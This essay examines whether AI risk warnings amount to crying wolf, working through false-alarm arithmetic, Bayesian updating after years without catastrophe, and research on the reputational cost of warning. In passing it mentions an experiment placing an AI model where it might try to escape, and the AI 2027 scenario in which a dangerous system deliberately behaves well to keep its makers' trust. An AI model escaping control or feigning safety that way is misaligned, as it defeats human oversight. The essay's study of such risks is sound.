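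Geoffrey Hinton was among those accused of raising a false alarm. In 2023 he predicted that AI would be smarter than humans within 5 to 20 years. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that nobody can fairly say he was wrong until 2043.

She did find demands for strict rules on models that turned out to be harmless. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, proposed tight controls on models trained with more than 10^23 arithmetic operations, arguing that such a model might threaten human existence if it were badly misaligned. Meta had already released a model above that level for anyone to download. Someone also told her that StopAI, a protest group, had once claimed that every model above the same level risked causing extinction, but she could not confirm it.

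Hastings-Woodhouse argues that a call for regulation differs from a prediction of disaster, since people often take precautions against unlikely events. She is right, but a demand still implies something about probability. Someone who wants to delete every model above a certain size must think the chance of disaster justifies the loss. If many such models then prove harmless, they probably overestimated that chance. How serious the error was depends on whether they meant 50% or 1%, and people who make such demands rarely say.

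A warning can also mislead without predicting anything. In the comments on her post, a researcher complained about how a popular Twitter account had described one of his experiments. His team had deliberately put an AI model in a situation where it might try to escape, and the account presented the result as a sign that everyone might soon be dead. Another commenter called the account's summary fair, since any short version leaves things out. But readers who later learn about the set-up may trust the next alarming summary less, even though no prediction has failed.

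Hastings-Woodhouse wrote that if AI capable of disempowering humanity doesn't appear within ten years at most, it will be fair to say that the movement cried wolf. In the meantime, she wants forecasters to stress their uncertainty. One reader replied that urgent political action is very hard to get if every message is hedged, and that sounding too confident risks credibility only with technical people.

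A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, had raised a similar worry in 2023, soon after the two open letters. Its writer thought dangerous AI was probably more than ten years away. On that view, people would have seen useful products and some ordinary harms by 2028, and the alarm of 2023 would look silly. The real danger might be starting just then, and politicians who had felt foolish once would be harder to persuade.

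Some readers thought this unlikely because AI would be so impressive by then that nobody would laugh at the earlier warnings. Others answered that people who benefit from a technology and see no disaster will call it safe. The evidence so far favors the first group, since about as many Americans thought in late 2026 as in 2023 that AI could threaten humanity. But 2028 hasn't come, and the break-in at Hugging Face interrupted the quiet period imagined in the note.

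The same evidence counts against Roose's remark. He claimed that people were starting to discount the warnings, and the polls show no such decline.

### How many false alarms are worth it?

On her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet, the AI researcher Katja Grace argues that false alarms are nothing to be ashamed of. The boy in the fable lied, but people now say that anyone who sincerely worries about something that turns out fine was crying wolf. She reasons that if losing the flock is a hundred times as bad as responding to a false alarm, it is worth accepting as many as 99 false alarms to stop one real attack.

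A boy guarding a village's flock should decide when to shout "wolf" the same way a household decides whether to shelter from a tornado. If losing the flock is 100 times as bad for the village as a trip to the field, he should shout whenever the chance of a wolf is above 1%. *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, by Kat Woods, applies the same reasoning to the villagers. When no wolf appears after a 5% warning, they should ask whether a 5% chance is enough to justify precautions rather than conclude that the boy is unreliable.

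Grace's calculation leaves out the effect on later warnings. Suppose each false alarm makes the village 5 percentage points less likely to respond when a wolf really comes. Each false alarm then loses the village 1 for the trip plus 5% of a flock worth 100, or 6 in total. A real alarm saves 99 after subtracting the trip, so the alarms break even at about 16 false ones for each real one.

| Effect of one false alarm on the response to the next real one | False alarms worth bearing for each real attack |
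|---|---|
| None | 99 |
| 1 point lower | 49 |
| 5 points lower | 16 |
| 10 points lower | 9 |

The boy can also lose credibility by staying silent when a wolf comes, as the storm research found forecasters did when they missed tornadoes. This matters little in the example. If a missed wolf also lowered the later response by 5 points, the figure would rise only from 16 to 17.

Once lost credibility is counted, a worse disaster doesn't justify many more false alarms, though people sometimes argue that it does in the case of extinction. If the flock is worth a million, a loss of 5 points of credibility costs 50,000, because the next warning also protects something worth a million. The village should then tolerate about 20 false alarms, and a more valuable flock would not raise that number above 20. This assumes that a later warning will come and will matter as much as this one. Someone who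 thinks the present warning is the last chance should ignore her future credibility.

Nobody knows how much false alarms about AI reduce the response to later warnings. The studies of storm warnings disagree about whether false alarms reduce the response at all, and if the true effect is close to zero, Grace's 99 is about right.

A commenter on Grace's argument noticed a different problem. The people who give warnings and the people who act on them may have different amounts to gain or lose. The flock may be worth a hundred trips to the shepherd but only ten to his neighbours. They would stop coming if there were more than nine false alarms for each real attack, even if he still thought a twentieth was worth answering. Signing an open letter about AI takes a minute, while a six-month pause would cost companies and their customers a great deal. They can reasonably want a higher probability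 of harm before they act than the signatories wanted before they signed.

Grace sees that her argument could excuse someone who raises alarms forever without ever being right. She wants people to record the probabilities that a person or movement gives and check them against what happens. Weather forecasters can build up such a record quickly, unlike someone who gives a single warning about an event that has not yet happened.

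### What three quiet years prove

For a warning of that kind, the only record so far is that nothing has happened. How much this should change anyone's mind depends on what the warning was. Suppose that in 2023 someone gave equal odds to three views:

- AI is dangerous now, with a 10% chance of catastrophe each year.
- AI will be dangerous only past a capability that no system has yet reached.
- AI is not dangerous.

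Three years then pass without a catastrophe, and no system reaches the critical capability. If the first view is right, the chance of three quiet years was 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.729. On the other two views quiet was certain, so the chance was 1. Since the three views started level, the new probability of each is its own number divided by the total:

0.729 / (0.729 + 1 + 1) = 0.27

So the first view falls from 33% to 27%, and the other two each rise to 37%. The probability that AI is or will be dangerous, which is the sum of the first two views, falls from 67% to 63%.

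| Years without catastrophe | Dangerous now | Dangerous past a later capability | Not dangerous | Total danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 67% |
| 3 | 27% | 37% | 37% | 63% |
| 10 | 15% | 43% | 43% | 57% |
| 20 | 6% | 47% | 47% | 53% |

The numbers are invented, and equal starting odds favour the warnings. But a sceptic who initially gave each of the two dangerous views only a 5% chance would lower their estimate just as little, from a total of 10% to about 9%.

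Someone who warned that AI was already dangerous should lose some credibility as years pass without visible harm, and most of it after 20 years. But most of the best-known warnings said that AI would become dangerous later, and those years don't count against them at all.

### Can anything count against a conditional warning?

The total in the last column of the table never drops below 50%, however many years pass without harm, because waiting does not help distinguish the second view from the third. A sceptic should find this annoying. An advocate can say after every harmless model that the next one will be dangerous. She may be right, but she could say the same if she were wrong, and it seems unfair that nothing should count against her.

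The objection is a good one against a warning that leaves the dangerous capability vague. It is weaker against someone who specifies the capability in advance, because progress without harm then counts against her warning, even though the passage of time alone does not. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that a critical capability exists. If it does, it is equally likely to be any of ten levels, which she describes in advance, and crossing it would soon bring a catastrophe that nobody could miss. If systems then pass five of the ten levels without a catastrophe, half of her dangerous possibilities are ruled out, and the probability that a critical capability exists falls from 50% to about 33%.

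By this reasoning, the years since 2023 are stronger evidence than the table suggests. AI improved enormously in that time, so anyone whose list of dangerous capability levels included today's systems should now be less worried about the remaining levels. Few advocates published such a list, so it is hard to say who should have changed their minds. The reasoning also assumes that catastrophe would soon follow once AI reached a dangerous level, which is doubtful. In *AI 2027*, the dangerous system deliberately behaves well because it gains more by keeping its makers' trust, so the absence of visible harm in that scenario doesn't show that the system is safe.

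Smaller events in the meantime can also help test a conditional warning. Suppose an incident like the one at Hugging Face is twice as likely if AI is or will be dangerous as if AI is harmless. Then it raises the total in the table after three years from 63% to 78%, which more than cancels the effect of three years without visible harm. A sceptic can reply that careless companies would have had the same accident with a technology that could never threaten humanity. If so, the incident is equally likely either way, and the total stays at 63%. The two sides would argue less about this if they had written down the odds of such an incident before July 2026.

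Forecasts of what AI will be able to do are easier to check than forecasts of harm. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to define that prediction precisely enough that it could be proven wrong, and puts its chance of coming true at around 6%. It gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but wishes the company had also said what it expected to happen before then. The AI Futures Project does forecast the intermediate steps in detail, then measures how far reality is ahead or behind and updates its forecast.

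A conditional warning says that harm will follow if AI reaches a certain level, and these checks show only whether AI reaches that level on time. *AI 2027* could be right about every date and revenue figure and still be wrong about the danger. Evidence on the danger has to come from incidents and from experiments on how AI systems behave when they have the chance to disobey.

### Warnings that people keep to themselves

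Fear of being accused of crying wolf may also stop people from giving warnings. Across ten studies with 5,342 participants, *Crying wolf: Warning about societal risks can be reputationally risky* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) found that people hesitate to warn of unlikely disasters because they expect blame if nothing happens.

In one study, 397 Americans imagined being experts who saw a 5% chance of a deadly new virus within three years. They could warn society and recommend a $10 billion vaccine, but the money would be wasted if the virus never came. Their willingness to warn averaged 5.25 on a scale from 1 to 7 when they could stay anonymous, and 4.56 when everyone would know who they were.

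The fear of blame was stronger for unlikely dangers than for likely ones. In another study, some participants read about a storm with a 1% chance of killing 100 million people, and others read about one with a 99% chance of killing a million. The expected number of deaths is about the same, but the first group was more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income to avoid putting their name to the warning. The team also asked 500 AI researchers about risks from AI. The researchers too expected more criticism for warning of an unlikely major harm than of a likely smaller one, even though both deserved equal preparation.

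All of these people were imagining a situation, and the differences are modest. Most were still fairly willing to speak when the chance of a virus was 5%. But they had good reason to expect blame, since judges and lawyers in a further study thought a decision to warn was less justified if the danger had not materialised. The absence of harm is very weak evidence about whether the decision was justified. If someone says there is a 5% chance of disaster and nothing happens, the odds of her view against the view that there was never any danger fall by only a twentieth.

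The team suggests several remedies, including anonymous channels for experts. These would probably bring out more warnings, but they would lose the support of named colleagues, which gave Jacob Coxon's resignation some of its force. An easier remedy is for people to state the odds when they give a warning. When a danger never came, participants thought the person who had warned of it was more trustworthy and less to blame if she had said at the time how unlikely it was. Neither of the 2023 open letters gave a probability.

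People were also much more willing to warn if others already had, which helps explain why warnings about AI so often come as letters with hundreds of signatures. The first person to warn usually thinks the danger is very likely or doesn't mind looking foolish, so the public hears most from the people who are most certain. Someone who thinks there is a 3% chance of disaster may say nothing, even though her estimate would hardly be wrong if no disaster came.
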